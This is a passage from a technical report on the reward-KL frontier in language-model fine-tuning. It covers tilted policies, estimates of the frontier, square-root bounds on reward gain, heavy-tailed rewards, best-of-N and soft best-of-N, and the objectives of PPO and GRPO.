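The two-way formula has an obvious practical problem: it involves the optimal policy, which nobody has. Monteiro Paes and colleagues get around this by rewriting the gain. Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/λ)/Z be the ratio of a response's probability under the tilted policy to its probability under the reference. The expected reward of the tilted policy is E_ref[w·r], and the average of w under the reference is 1. Therefore

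E_λ[r] − E_ref[r] = E_ref[w·r] − E_ref[w]·E_ref[r] = Cov_ref(r, w).

The gain is the covariance, under the reference policy, between a response's reward r and its weight w. If all of the reference policy's responses have the same reward, the covariance is zero and no KL budget yields a gain. The formula also gives the gain in a second reward that the policy was not optimised for, with that reward in place of r and w unchanged. This is useful when r is only a proxy.

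An estimate of the frontier takes four steps:

1. Draw n responses to a prompt from the reference policy and score them.
2. For a chosen λ, give each response a weight wᵢ proportional to exp(rᵢ/λ), scaled so that the weights sum to one.
3. Estimate the optimal reward as Σ wᵢrᵢ, and the KL as Σ wᵢrᵢ/λ − log Ẑ, where Ẑ is the average of exp(rᵢ/λ) over the samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other values of λ, using the same samples.

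There is no training, and the procedure doesn't even need the model's log-probabilities. (Anyone using the version with two rewards should take the formula from the paper's appendix, because the definition in the main text has them the wrong way round in one term.)

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the curve of reward gain against KL divergence for two tasks. In the first, Zephyr-7B answered prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and a reward model scored the responses for safety. In the second, Pythia-1B summarised Reddit posts. They drew 10,000 responses per prompt and varied λ from 0.01 to 10. The largest estimated gains were 2.764 reward points for safety, at 9.14 nats, and 0.387 points for summaries, at 7.96 nats. Fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, and the curves for 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly coincided over most of the range. With only 10 or 100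 samples, the estimated rewards were too low and the curves ended at a smaller KL divergence.

The reward estimate Σ wᵢrᵢ is the expected reward from drawing sample i with probability wᵢ, which is soft best-of-N with N = n. For a given λ, soft best-of-N never has a higher expected reward than the tilted policy, so the estimate is too low on average. The KL estimate is the divergence of the weights from equal weights, so it can't exceed log n.

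For 10,000 samples that ceiling is 9.21 nats, and the safety curve stops at 9.14. At that point nearly all the weight for each prompt is on a single response, so where the curve ends depends more on the sample size than on Zephyr. The true frontier probably continues well past that point.

### Why a small λ is hard

Importance sampling estimates averages under one distribution by reweighting samples from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that it takes about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the distribution that supplies the samples. The result holds both for exactly known weights and for weights scaled to sum to one, as here. That is about 150 samples at 5 nats, 8,100 at 9 nats, and 485 million at 20 nats. Lowering λ raises the KL, so the number of samples needed grows very quickly towards the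 right of the plot.

This threshold is accurate only if the log of the weight w is usually close to its average, which is common in large systems but not in small ones such as the three-response example. The variance formula that Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive is more useful for small systems. At λ = 0.336, where the gain is 0.232, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.02 for 1,000 samples and about 0.006 for 10,000.

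With too few samples, the estimate can be badly wrong and still look stable. Suppose the KL is 20 nats and there are 10,000 samples. A typical response from the tilted policy might then be hundreds of millions of times likelier under that policy than under the reference. But by Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem, there is at least a 99.5% chance that the estimate puts all the probability on responses that tilting made at most about 2 million times likelier, because no others were sampled. For the same reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the sample variance to judge convergence.

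Error bars also require the squared weights to have a finite average. Monteiro Paes and colleagues need this condition to prove that their estimates converge at the usual rate of 1/√n. If the probability of a reward above t falls like exp(−t), Z is finite for any λ above 1, but the 1/√n result needs λ above 2. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives an example from rare-event simulation in which the mean squared error is infinite although the KL is finite. Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem still applies, but its error bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4). A real model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has no infinite averages, but its largest weights can be big enough to cause the same problem at any practical sample size.

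A small λ isn't always a problem. At λ = 0.1 in the three-response example, the standard error with 1,000 samples is only 0.005, lower than at λ = 0.336, even though the KL is almost seven times as large. The best response has a probability of 0.05, so it appears about 50 times in 1,000 draws, and there is nothing better to find. *Fundamental limits for weighted empirical approximations of exponentially tilted distributions*, by Iyer, Mandal and colleagues, finds a similar split: strong tilting is fundamentally hard for unbounded quantities, but takes far fewer samples for bounded ones. For a language model, the difficulty depends on whether its best responses are common enough to appear in the sample.

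### Many prompts, one λ

Everything so far concerns a single prompt, but published plots average over many prompts. There are two ways to extend the frontier to many prompts, and they give different curves. Yang and colleagues cap the KL separately for each prompt, so each prompt has its own λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues penalise the average KL, with one λ for all prompts.

Suppose two prompts are equally common, and one is the three-response example while the other is a copy with rewards half as large. If each prompt is capped at 0.425 nats, the average gain is 0.174. If only the average is capped at 0.425 nats, the best policy has λ at about 0.274 for both prompts. It uses 0.74 nats on the prompt with the larger rewards and 0.11 on the other, which raises the average gain to 0.189. The policy with equal caps is optimal for each prompt alone, but it falls below the averaged frontier.

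A common λ therefore assumes that a developer is free to move KL from prompts where it adds little reward to prompts where it adds more. If a large change on any single prompt is dangerous in itself, separate KL caps for each prompt make more sense.

It also assumes that a point of reward has the same value on every prompt. Doubling all the rewards for one prompt has the same effect on the policy as halving λ for that prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a one-point lead means a 73% preference on every prompt. That makes points comparable as odds but not equally important. Under this assumption, a 73% preference between two jokes still counts as much as one between two answers about a drug overdose.

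Given these assumptions, the calculation estimates the reward and KL for each prompt at the same λ, averages both over prompts, and repeats this for other values of λ. Pooling all the responses before computing the weights would be a mistake, because it would shift weight towards prompts that happen to have high scores, and a policy has no control over which prompts it receives.

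## Why does reward grow roughly as the square root of KL?

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained chat models of seven sizes with PPO. During training, the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL, so four times the KL brought about twice the gain. This was two years before anyone explained the pattern with a proof about language models. The KL penalty had little effect on the pattern, because its coefficient λ was 0.001 and KL usually stayed below 100 nats, which kept the penalty below 0.1 reward points.

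*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-3 models. For both PPO and best-of-N, scores from the reward model being optimised appeared to eventually grow roughly linearly in √KL, though a straight line fitted the best-of-N scores poorly. PPO also used far more KL than best-of-N.

### An argument from small changes

Bai and colleagues suggested a simple reason for the square root. If training moves the policy a small distance ε in some direction, the gain in expected reward is proportional to ε, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the responses. KL is zero at the reference policy and can't be negative, so it has a minimum there and grows like ε² nearby. The gain is therefore proportional to √KL.

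For the tilted policy, the derivatives of ψ also give the constant. At small KL,

gain ≈ √(2 · variance · KL),

where the variance is that of the reward under the reference policy. Moving in any other direction gives a smaller constant but the same shape. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the reward at all. A method that wastes KL in this way can still follow a square-root law, just with a lower slope, which may be what PPO was doing.

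A KL of tens of nats is not a small change in total, but it can be small for each token. For example, 20 nats over 500 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token. If the reward were a sum of independent contributions from the tokens, the gains and the KLs would both add up, and the square-root law would still hold at a large total KL. Real reward models don't work like that, so this argument makes the law plausible but doesn't establish it.

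### The ceiling

Bai and colleagues also guessed that the straight line might be an upper bound. Mroueh (2024) proved a bound of this kind in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, and Mroueh and Nitsure presented a later version at ICLR 2026.

The proof starts from the Donsker-Varadhan formula. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) states the part needed here: for any function f of the response,

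E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(f)].

With f = r/λ, this is the inequality behind the straight lines that enclose the exact frontier. Now let μ be the average reward under the reference, set f = (r − μ)/λ, and multiply by λ:

E_π[r] − μ ≤ λ KL(π‖π_ref) + λ log E_ref[exp((r − μ)/λ)].

The last term depends on the reference policy and the reward, but not on π. To control it, Mroueh assumes that the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy with parameter σ, which means that

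log E_ref[exp(s(r − μ))] ≤ σ²s²/2 for every s.

Roughly speaking, rewards far from the average are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Putting s = 1/λ gives

E_π[r] − μ ≤ λ KL(π‖π_ref) + σ²/(2λ).

This holds for every positive λ, so we can pick the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is λ = σ/√(2KL), at which the two terms are equal, and the result is

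E_π[r] − μ ≤ √(2σ² KL(π‖π_ref)).

If σ is 1, a policy can gain at most 2 points of reward with 2 nats of KL, and at most 4 points with 8 nats. The bound also holds for averages over many prompts, as long as one σ is large enough for all of them, because λ can be chosen after averaging.

*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) applies the same bound to the penalised objective, expected reward minus λ times KL, which can therefore be at most μ + σ²/(2λ). If the reference policy's average reward μ is negative, no policy can make the objective positive once λ exceeds σ²/(2|μ|).

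### Bounded rewards

When all rewards lie in an interval of width b, there is a shorter proof. Moving a probability of TV from some responses to others can raise the average reward by at most b · TV, where TV is the total variation between the two policies. Pinsker's inequality states that TV ≤ √(KL/2). Together these give

E_π[r] − μ ≤ b √(KL/2).

This is the sub-Gaussian bound with σ = b/2, the value Hoeffding's lemma gives for any reward in an interval of width b. Mroueh states the Pinsker version in terms of the largest absolute reward instead of the width. The two bounds agree for rewards between −1 and 1, but Mroueh's is twice as large for rewards between 0 and 1. Subtracting ½ from every reward removes the difference.

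Mroueh prefers the sub-Gaussian version because a typical reward model ends in a linear layer, which puts no fixed limit on its scores. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so a highest score exists, but nobody knows it and it may be far above the scores that responses normally get.

### Why a better algorithm doesn't help

Like the exact frontier, the bound holds for every policy, no matter how a developer found that policy. The bound changes only if σ changes, and σ depends on the reward and the reference policy.

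Mroueh quotes a textbook lemma that makes the connection tighter. If every policy obeys the square-root bound, then the reward under the reference must satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition for all positive s. The ceiling is thus another way of describing the upper tail of the reference policy's rewards. To raise it, a developer needs a reference policy that more often produces unusually good responses. (Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies σ by ten, but that achieves nothing.)

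An upper bound doesn't explain why measured curves follow a square root, since a curve of any shape can lie below it. Mroueh remarks that the bounds are often tight in practice, but they can't have been tight for both methods in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where PPO needed much more KL than best-of-N for the same gain. For PPO, the argument from small changes seems the better explanation.

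### Exact for a Gaussian, loose elsewhere

If the reward has a normal distribution under the reference policy, the sub-Gaussian condition holds with equality. Tilting then shifts the distribution up by σ²/λ without changing its spread, and the KL is σ²/(2λ²). As Monteiro Paes and colleagues note, the gain is exactly √(2σ²KL), so the bound and the frontier are the same curve.

The rewards in the three-response example are far from normally distributed. They run from 0.016 to 0.820, so setting σ to half the range gives σ = 0.402. At 0.425 nats, the bound then allows a gain of 0.37, while the optimal policy gains 0.23. A smaller σ also satisfies the condition, and a numerical search puts the smallest at about 0.303.

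| KL (nats) | Largest possible gain | Bound with σ = 0.402 | Bound with σ = 0.303 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.024 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.141 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 0.425 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 1.535 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 2.910 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

With the smaller σ, the bound touches the frontier at about 2.6 nats and lies above it everywhere else. With the larger σ, the bound allows an average reward higher than that of the best response at large enough KL.

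The standard deviation of the reference policy's rewards is easy to estimate from samples, but using it as σ gives the right slope only near zero KL. In this example it is 0.178, which would give a "limit" of 0.16 at 0.425 nats, well below the 0.23 that the tilted policy achieves. At larger KL, the rare high-reward response matters a lot, even though it contributes little to the variance.

The bound is even less useful for a difficult task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the reference policy succeeds one time in 1,000, reaching a 50% success rate takes 2.76 nats, as in the earlier example of a rare response. At that KL, the bound with σ = ½ allows a gain of about 1.2, more than the reward's whole range. The square-root shape is also wrong, since going from 25% to 50% success multiplies the KL by about 2.4, whereas a square-root law would require a factor of 4.

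### Heavier tails

Some rewards have upper tails that are too heavy to be sub-Gaussian. Mroueh's next case is the sub-gamma reward, which satisfies

log E_ref[exp(s(r − μ))] ≤ σ²s² / (2(1 − cs)) for s between 0 and 1/c.

Here c measures how slowly the upper tail falls off. The same derivation now gives

E_π[r] − μ ≤ √(2σ² KL) + c KL.

The linear term exceeds the square-root term above 2σ²/c² nats. For instance, if the probability of a reward above t is exp(−t), then σ = c = 1 and the linear term is larger beyond 2 nats. At 10 nats, the bound is 14.5 and the optimal policy gains 12.6. The square-root term alone would allow a gain of only 4.5.

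With still heavier tails, a KL budget may not limit the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart (2024)* made this point about RLHF, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) develop it further in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Suppose the probability of a reward above t is exp(−√t). A policy could follow the reference 99.9% of the time and otherwise sample from the reference's responses with rewards above 10,000. Its KL would be at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 nats, and it would gain about 10 points. Raising the threshold to a million and sampling above it one time in 10,000 keeps the KL within 0.1 nats and gains about 100 points. Still higher thresholds, sampled more rarely, can increase the gain without limit under the same KL budget.

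This is a mathematical possibility more than a description of current reward models. Zhang and colleagues say that common open-source reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they had to create heavy tails artificially for some of their experiments.

### Using the fine-tuned policy's tail as well

The bound so far uses only the spread of rewards under the reference policy. If the fine-tuned policy's rewards are also sub-Gaussian, with parameter σ_π, one can swap the two policies in the proof. Writing σ_ref for the reference policy's parameter, Mroueh obtains

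E_π[r] − μ ≤ √(2 · min[σ_ref² KL(π‖π_ref), σ_π² KL(π_ref‖π)]).

In the three-response example at λ = 0.336, the second divergence is 0.267 nats. Half the range is a valid σ for both policies, so the limit on the gain falls from 0.37 to 0.29. At λ = 0.1, the second divergence is 4.36 nats and the first is 2.91, so swapping them no longer lowers the limit with that σ.

Mroueh's full result connects these two cases through the Rényi divergence of order α,

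D_α(π‖π_ref) = log [Σ_y π(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α)] / (α − 1),

which approaches KL as α approaches 1 and never decreases as α rises. For α between 0 and 1,

E_π[r] − μ ≤ √(2[(1 − α)σ_π² + ασ_ref²] · D_α(π‖π_ref)/α).

Constraining D_α instead of KL, with α below 1, cannot lower the best attainable reward at the same numerical budget. D_α is never larger than KL when α is below 1, so every policy that satisfies the KL cap also satisfies the D_α cap. Mroueh suggests that the limit on reward might be lower under D_α, and cites experiments by Wang and colleagues in which related divergences gave lower rewards than KL did. Those lower rewards must have another cause, such as a different effective budget or imperfect optimisation.

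Raising the probability of the response from 0.001 under the reference policy to 0.5 takes 2.76 nats of KL, but only 0.63 nats of Rényi divergence at order ½ and 5.52 nats at order 2. Compared with KL, orders below 1 therefore restrain a policy less when it moves towards rare responses, and orders above 1 restrain it more.

Zhang and colleagues use Rényi divergences of order above 1 to deal with heavy tails. The policy with a threshold of 10,000 has a KL of at most 0.1 nats, but its Rényi divergence at order 2 is about 86 nats. They prove that a cap on D_α with α above 1 keeps the gain finite for rewards whose tail falls like exp(−t^θ), for any positive θ. Their bound contains additive constants that don't vanish when the two policies are identical, so it is more useful for showing that a limit exists than for estimating it. Under this cap, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability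 by (r − t)^(1/(α−1)) for rewards above some threshold t, and drops every response below it. At order 2, a response's weight therefore grows only linearly with its reward, instead of exponentially as it does under a KL cap.

### A cap on reward only

All these inequalities compare average rewards, and policies with the same average reward can behave very differently. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally among four responses, where A and B have a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. One fine-tuned policy always answers A, and another always answers B. Both have a KL of log 4, or 1.39 nats, and both gain 0.5, which is within the limit of 0.83. But they never give the same response, so the total variation between them is 1, the maximum. The square-root law limits only the gain in average reward, so showing that two high-reward policies are similar requires a separate bound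 on the distance between them.

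## How close does best-of-N come to the frontier?

Best-of-N is the easiest method to compare with the frontier because its distribution has an exact formula. Rank the possible responses to a prompt by reward, and assume that no two rewards are equal. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the reference policy has a reward no higher than y's, and F⁻(y) the probability that its reward is strictly lower. The best of N draws is no better than y only if all N of them are no better than y, which has probability F(y)^N. As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show, this gives

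π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

In the three-response example, the reference probabilities, from worst response to best, are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, so F is 0.75, 0.95 and 1. With N = 4, the fourth powers of F are 0.316, 0.815 and 1, so best-of-4 returns the three responses with probabilities 0.316, 0.498 and 0.186.

### The formula log N − (N−1)/N

For years, papers on best-of-N, including the one by Gao and colleagues, gave its KL divergence from the reference as log N − (N−1)/N. The derivation places the responses side by side on a line from 0 to 1, in order of increasing reward, and gives each an interval as long as its reference probability. Drawing a response from the reference is then the same as picking a uniformly random point u on the line. Best-of-N takes the rightmost of N such points, which has density N·u^(N−1), while a single point has density 1. The KL divergence between these two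 distributions is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) for the rightmost point. Since log u averages −1/N for that point, the result is log N − (N−1)/N.

But this is a divergence between distributions over points, and many points represent the same response. Merging those points can lower the KL divergence but never raise it (the data processing inequality), so the formula is an upper bound on the KL of best-of-N.

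Mroueh proves the same bound by turning each draw into an exponential random variable. The best reward corresponds to the maximum of N such variables, and the KL divergence between that maximum and a single variable is again log N − (N−1)/N. The proof also covers infinite sets of responses, and it allows ties as long as responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. The formula is exact if rewards vary continuously and no two responses have the same reward.

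A language model has a finite number of responses, so the formula is always slightly too high for N above 1. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2N(N−1) times the probability that two draws from the reference are identical. If that probability is one in a trillion, the error at N = 10,000 is at most 0.0002 nats. The error can be large for prompts with short, predictable answers. When Gemma 9B was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above the true value at N = 20. In the three-response example with N = 4, the formula gives 0.636 nats and the true value is 0.425. Older plots based on the formula may therefore have put best-of-N too far to the right, which makes it look worse than it is.

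Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that needs only the reference probability ε of the response that best-of-N returned:

(1−ε)^N · [log N + (N−1) log(1−ε) − (N−1)/N] + [1 − (1−ε)^N] · log([1 − (1−ε)^N] / ε).

The new formula is almost the same as the old one when Nε is tiny, and approaches −log ε, the KL divergence of a policy that always gives that response, as Nε grows. In the three-response example its average is 0.515 nats, which is better than the old formula's 0.636 but still too high. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average is never below the true KL. They have no proof, but the conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

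### Ranks and rewards

In the three-response example, best-of-4 has an expected reward of 0.239 at 0.425 nats, while the optimal policy at the same divergence has 0.318. The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.086, so best-of-4 gets about two thirds of the possible gain.

Best-of-N falls short of the frontier because it uses only the order of the rewards. Best-of-4 raises the probability of the middle response from 0.2 to 0.498, although that response has a reward of only 0.164, compared with 0.016 for the worst response and 0.820 for the best. It would be the same policy if the middle reward were 0.02 or 0.81. The tilted policy keeps the middle response at 0.193 and gives the best response a probability of 0.340. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* finds that best-of-N gets close to the frontier only at about N = 50. By then its reward is 0.770, compared with an optimum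 of 0.778, because both policies nearly always give the best response.

A policy is on the frontier if the log of its probability ratio, log(π/π_ref), increases linearly with reward. For best-of-4, the three log ratios are −0.863, 0.912 and 1.311, so it would be exactly optimal if the middle response had a reward of 0.673, which is 82% of the way from the worst reward to the best. In the example, the middle reward is 18% of the way.

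Balasundaram and Rameshwar work out the continuous version in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. When rewards vary continuously, the probability ratio for best-of-N is N·F^(N−1). Setting its log equal to r/λ plus a constant gives

F(r) = exp[(r − b) / ((N−1)λ)] for r up to b,

where b is the highest possible reward. They prove that best-of-N and the tilted policy coincide only for reward distributions of this kind, known as shifted exponentials. The amount by which a response falls short of b must follow an exponential distribution, so rewards close to the maximum are the most common.

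With this reward distribution, best-of-N matches a tilted policy for every N, because changing N only changes the matching λ. The whole best-of-N curve therefore lies on the frontier. If the average shortfall is 1, for instance, best-of-2 is the tilted policy with λ = 1 and best-of-11 is the tilted policy with λ = 0.1. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also check a discrete version, with d equally likely responses whose rewards are spaced to match this distribution. The KL divergence between best-of-N and the tilted policy is then about N / (8(N−2)d²), or 0.000016 nats for N = 10 and d = 100.

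Best-of-N comes less close to the frontier when rewards are normally distributed, but it still does well. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the known result that the best of N such rewards is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, and approaches that value as N grows. The frontier for normal rewards is √(2KL) standard deviations above the mean, and the KL of best-of-N is about log N − 1, so the ratio of best-of-N's gain to the frontier's tends to 1. The ratio is 91% at N = 4 and 95% at N = 10,000.

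### Win rate

Many evaluations report a win rate instead of an average reward. The win rate is the probability that a response from the new policy scores higher than a fresh response from the reference, with ties counted as half. Best-of-N has a win rate of N/(N+1) when there are no ties, because each of the N+1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-N chooses from N of them. Beirami and colleagues prove that ties can only lower this figure.

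The win rate is the average reward when each response's reward is its percentile among the reference policy's responses, so it has its own frontier. The table compares best-of-N with the highest possible values at the same KL, assuming continuous rewards. The last two columns assume normally distributed rewards and are in standard deviations.

| N | KL (nats) | Win rate | Highest possible win rate | Reward gain | Highest possible gain |
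|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.676 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.403 | 0.9091 | 0.9095 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 0.9901 | 0.9901 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 10,000 | 8.210 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

Best-of-N is almost optimal for win rate because both depend only on the order of the rewards. Even in the three-response example, best-of-4 has a win rate of 0.7229, and no policy with the same KL can exceed 0.7230. But best-of-4 misses a third of the possible gain in reward.

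So a near-optimal win rate doesn't show that a policy is near the reward-KL frontier. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that the difference matters in practice because a response that begins with a refusal and then gives dangerous instructions might beat one that gives them straight away, even though both are unsafe.

### Equivalence for long responses

Yang and colleagues study the limit of very long responses. They assume that the reference policy draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution, and that the reward is the sum of per-token rewards. They let N grow exponentially with length, as N = exp(mδ), where δ is the KL budget per token.

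Under these assumptions, a response's reward depends only on how often each token appears. The probability that a reference draw has a particular mix of tokens is roughly exp(−mk), where k is the KL divergence of that mix from the reference's token distribution. A set of exp(mδ) draws will therefore almost certainly include a given mix if k is below δ and miss it if k is above δ. Best-of-N then returns a response whose mix is close to the best available within δ nats per token, which is also the mix the tilted policy produces.

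From this Yang and colleagues prove that the two policies have the same reward per token in the limit, and that

KL(π_N‖π_λ) / m → 0,

where π_λ is the tilted policy with a total KL of mδ. The division by m matters. The theorem would still hold if the total divergence grew like √m, which is 22 nats for 500 tokens, so it doesn't show that the two distributions over whole responses become close. They do differ in structure. The tilted policy keeps the tokens independent, but best-of-N does not. In a two-token example with N = 2, best-of-N picks a certain token in first place 33% of the time, and equally often in second place. If the choices were independent, both tokens would match 11% of the time, but the actual figure is 8%.

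Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to Markov sequences, in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, with a reward that is a sum over neighbouring contexts. Formally, this covers any language model with a limited context window. But the proof relies on responses long enough for the same contexts to recur many times, and a context of a thousand tokens will almost never recur in a real model's response. The reward for an essay also isn't usually a sum of local scores. The theorems help explain why best-of-N can do well, but they don't predict how well it does at N = 100 on a real prompt.

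Yang and colleagues also ran small numerical checks without taking the limit. With random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the tilted policy stayed below 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. For best-of-4 in the three-response example, it is 0.24 nats. The rewards in these checks were logs of randomly chosen probabilities, so a single outcome rarely had a reward far above all the others.

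### Mroueh's bound for finite N

Mroueh offers a guarantee that needs neither long responses nor independent tokens. If rewards lie between −M and M, and λ is set so that the tilted policy has a KL of log N, then

KL(π_N‖π_λ) ≤ √(2π) · (M/λ) · (exp(2M/λ) − 1) / √N,

where the π under the square root is the number 3.14. The division by √N suggests that the two policies converge as N grows. But λ has to fall as N rises, and the exponential then grows faster than √N.

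In the three-response example with N = 4, centring the rewards gives M = 0.402, and λ = 0.210. The bound is 107 nats, while the true divergence is 0.60 nats.

For other bounded rewards, the bound is also true but too loose to show how close the policies are. Tilting can raise the log-probability of any response by at most 2M/λ, so the tilted policy's KL, which is log N here, is also at most 2M/λ. Substituting this in shows that the bound is always at least 1.25 · log N · (N−1)/√N. That is 57 nats at N = 100 and 1,154 nats at N = 10,000, although best-of-10,000 is only 8.2 nats from the reference.

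### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N removes the dependence on ranks with a small change to the selection step. It draws N responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). It approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ goes to zero, and the reference policy as λ grows. With λ fixed, it approaches the tilted policy π_λ as N increases.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

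KL(π_λ‖π_N,λ) ≤ log(1 + CV²/N),

where π_N,λ is the soft best-of-N policy and CV is the standard deviation of exp(r/λ) under the reference, divided by its mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/N. A similar result covers reward, where the relative shortfall also shrinks at least as fast as 1/N.

In the three-response example with λ = 0.336 and N = 100, soft best-of-N has an expected reward of 0.308 at a KL of 0.394 nats. The frontier reward at that KL is the same to three decimal places. The bound guarantees that the divergence from the tilted policy is at most 0.018 nats, and the actual divergence is about 0.0004 nats. The paper argues that 1/N is the best possible rate, but this can't be right for a fixed, finite set of responses. In that case, the error in each response's probability shrinks like 1/N, and KL is roughly quadratic in small errors,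 so the divergence shrinks like 1/N².

Soft best-of-N is still limited by the number of samples. No method that selects among N draws can make a response more than N times as likely as under the reference. With four draws, soft best-of-N produces the best response in the example at most 18.6% of the time for any λ, while the optimal policy at 0.425 nats produces it 34% of the time. The guarantee also weakens quickly as λ falls. For rewards between 0 and 1, 10,000 draws guarantee a divergence below 0.01 nats only if λ is at least 0.17.

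### The 2026 measurement

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested ordinary best-of-N on the two tasks where they had estimated the frontier, safety with Zephyr-7B and Reddit summaries with Pythia-1B. They took the safety prompts from BeaverTails and trained the safety reward model on human comparisons from a related dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. For the summaries, both the reference model and the reward model were versions of Pythia-1B fine-tuned on that task.

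N ranged from 1 to 10,000, and KL was measured with the estimator from Beirami and colleagues. In the plots, best-of-N lies on or near the frontier at every KL, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fall well below it. The largest gain in safety reward was 2.722 points for best-of-N, compared with 2.764 for the estimated frontier. For summaries, the largest gains were 0.385 and 0.387.

These maxima are weaker evidence than they seem. The frontier estimate ends where nearly all its weight is on the best of 10,000 samples, so its highest point is close to the average reward of best-of-10,000. The two would nearly agree at the right-hand end of the plot even if the true frontier were much higher. The middle of the plot is a better test because at N = 100, where the KL is about 3.6 nats, estimating the frontier takes far fewer than 10,000 samples.

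Best-of-N probably does well here and badly in the three-response example because the rewards are distributed differently. In that example, a rare response has an exceptional reward and a mediocre one scores just above the common answer, so best-of-4 usually misses the exceptional response and returns the mediocre one. Zephyr can write an enormous number of responses to each prompt, and if their scores are spread fairly smoothly, there is no such jump. With normally distributed scores, best-of-N would get 93% of the possible gain at N = 100, and the 7% gap would look small on a plot that also includes the trained policies. Best-of-N should therefore come near the frontier for ordinary reward distributions, but this isn't guaranteed. A difficult coding problem that the reference solves in a completely different way once in 10,000 attempts could be much more like the three-response example.

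Best-of-N could also have fallen short of the averaged frontier because it uses the same N for every prompt. Its KL is therefore about the same on each prompt, whereas the frontier allows more KL where rewards vary more. If rewards are normal on every prompt but their standard deviation varies between prompts by about half its average, equal KL gives up about 11% of the possible gain. Since best-of-N stayed close to the averaged frontier, the spread of rewards was probably fairly similar across the prompts in these two tasks.

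The result covers two small models, two reward models and KL values up to about 8 nats. It concerns only the reward that best-of-N selects on, which may be a flawed measure of what people want.

### The cost of sampling

Every answer from best-of-N takes N generations and N calls to the reward model. Because KL grows with log N, each additional nat multiplies both numbers by about 2.7. Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed almost 10,000 draws per prompt to approach the limit at the high end of their range, a number they call impractical for deployment.

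The method closest to the frontier may not get the most reward from a fixed number of draws. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-N with a procedure that keeps drawing until a response passes a reward threshold. If a quarter of reference responses pass, the procedure takes four draws on average and has a win rate of 0.875 at a KL divergence of 1.39 nats. Best-of-10 has a higher win rate, 0.909, at almost the same KL, but uses ten draws. With four draws, best-of-N has a win rate of only 0.8.

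Another way to save computation is to select while the response is being written. In the additive model with token rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that whole-response selection needs exponentially more draws as responses get longer. For 500 tokens, the best of 10,000 responses raises the average reward per token by less than 0.1. If half of all tokens earn 1 and half earn 0, taking the best of four candidates for each token raises the average from 0.5 to 0.94. This doesn't beat the frontier, because the KL is about 230 nats, far more than whole-response selection could reach with 10,000 draws. It also requires a reward for every partial response, which takes a lot of computation and is often unreliable. A compromise is to select among blocks of several tokens, which Beirami and colleagues say generally gives similar results with an N about ten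 times smaller.

Developers can also train a model to imitate best-of-N, so that each answer takes only one draw. Without such training, or selecting while the answer is being written, best-of-N would need about 1.3 billion draws per answer to reach a KL of 20 nats. Reinforcement learning can produce policies that far from the reference, and they also need only one draw per answer.

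## Do PPO, GRPO and DPO reach the same frontier?

In theory, PPO, GRPO and DPO can all have the same target, the tilted policy. An algorithm that fully maximised expected reward minus λ times KL, with a network able to represent every policy, would end exactly on the frontier, but a real training run may end elsewhere.

In PPO, the model writes a response y and the algorithm scores it as r(x,y) − λ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The average of this score over the model's own responses is the penalised objective, so making responses with above-average scores more likely increases that objective. The value network's predictions reduce noise and the limit on each round of updates slows the policy's movement, but neither changes the objective.

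The original GRPO divides the reward scores for each prompt by their standard deviation but does not rescale the KL term. This has the same effect as multiplying λ by that standard deviation. The target for each prompt is still a tilted policy, but λ now varies between prompts, so the average over prompts falls somewhat below the frontier.

### How the KL penalty enters the gradient

Developers estimate KL from the tokens that the model happens to write. With ρ = π_ref/π for a token, the two common estimates are

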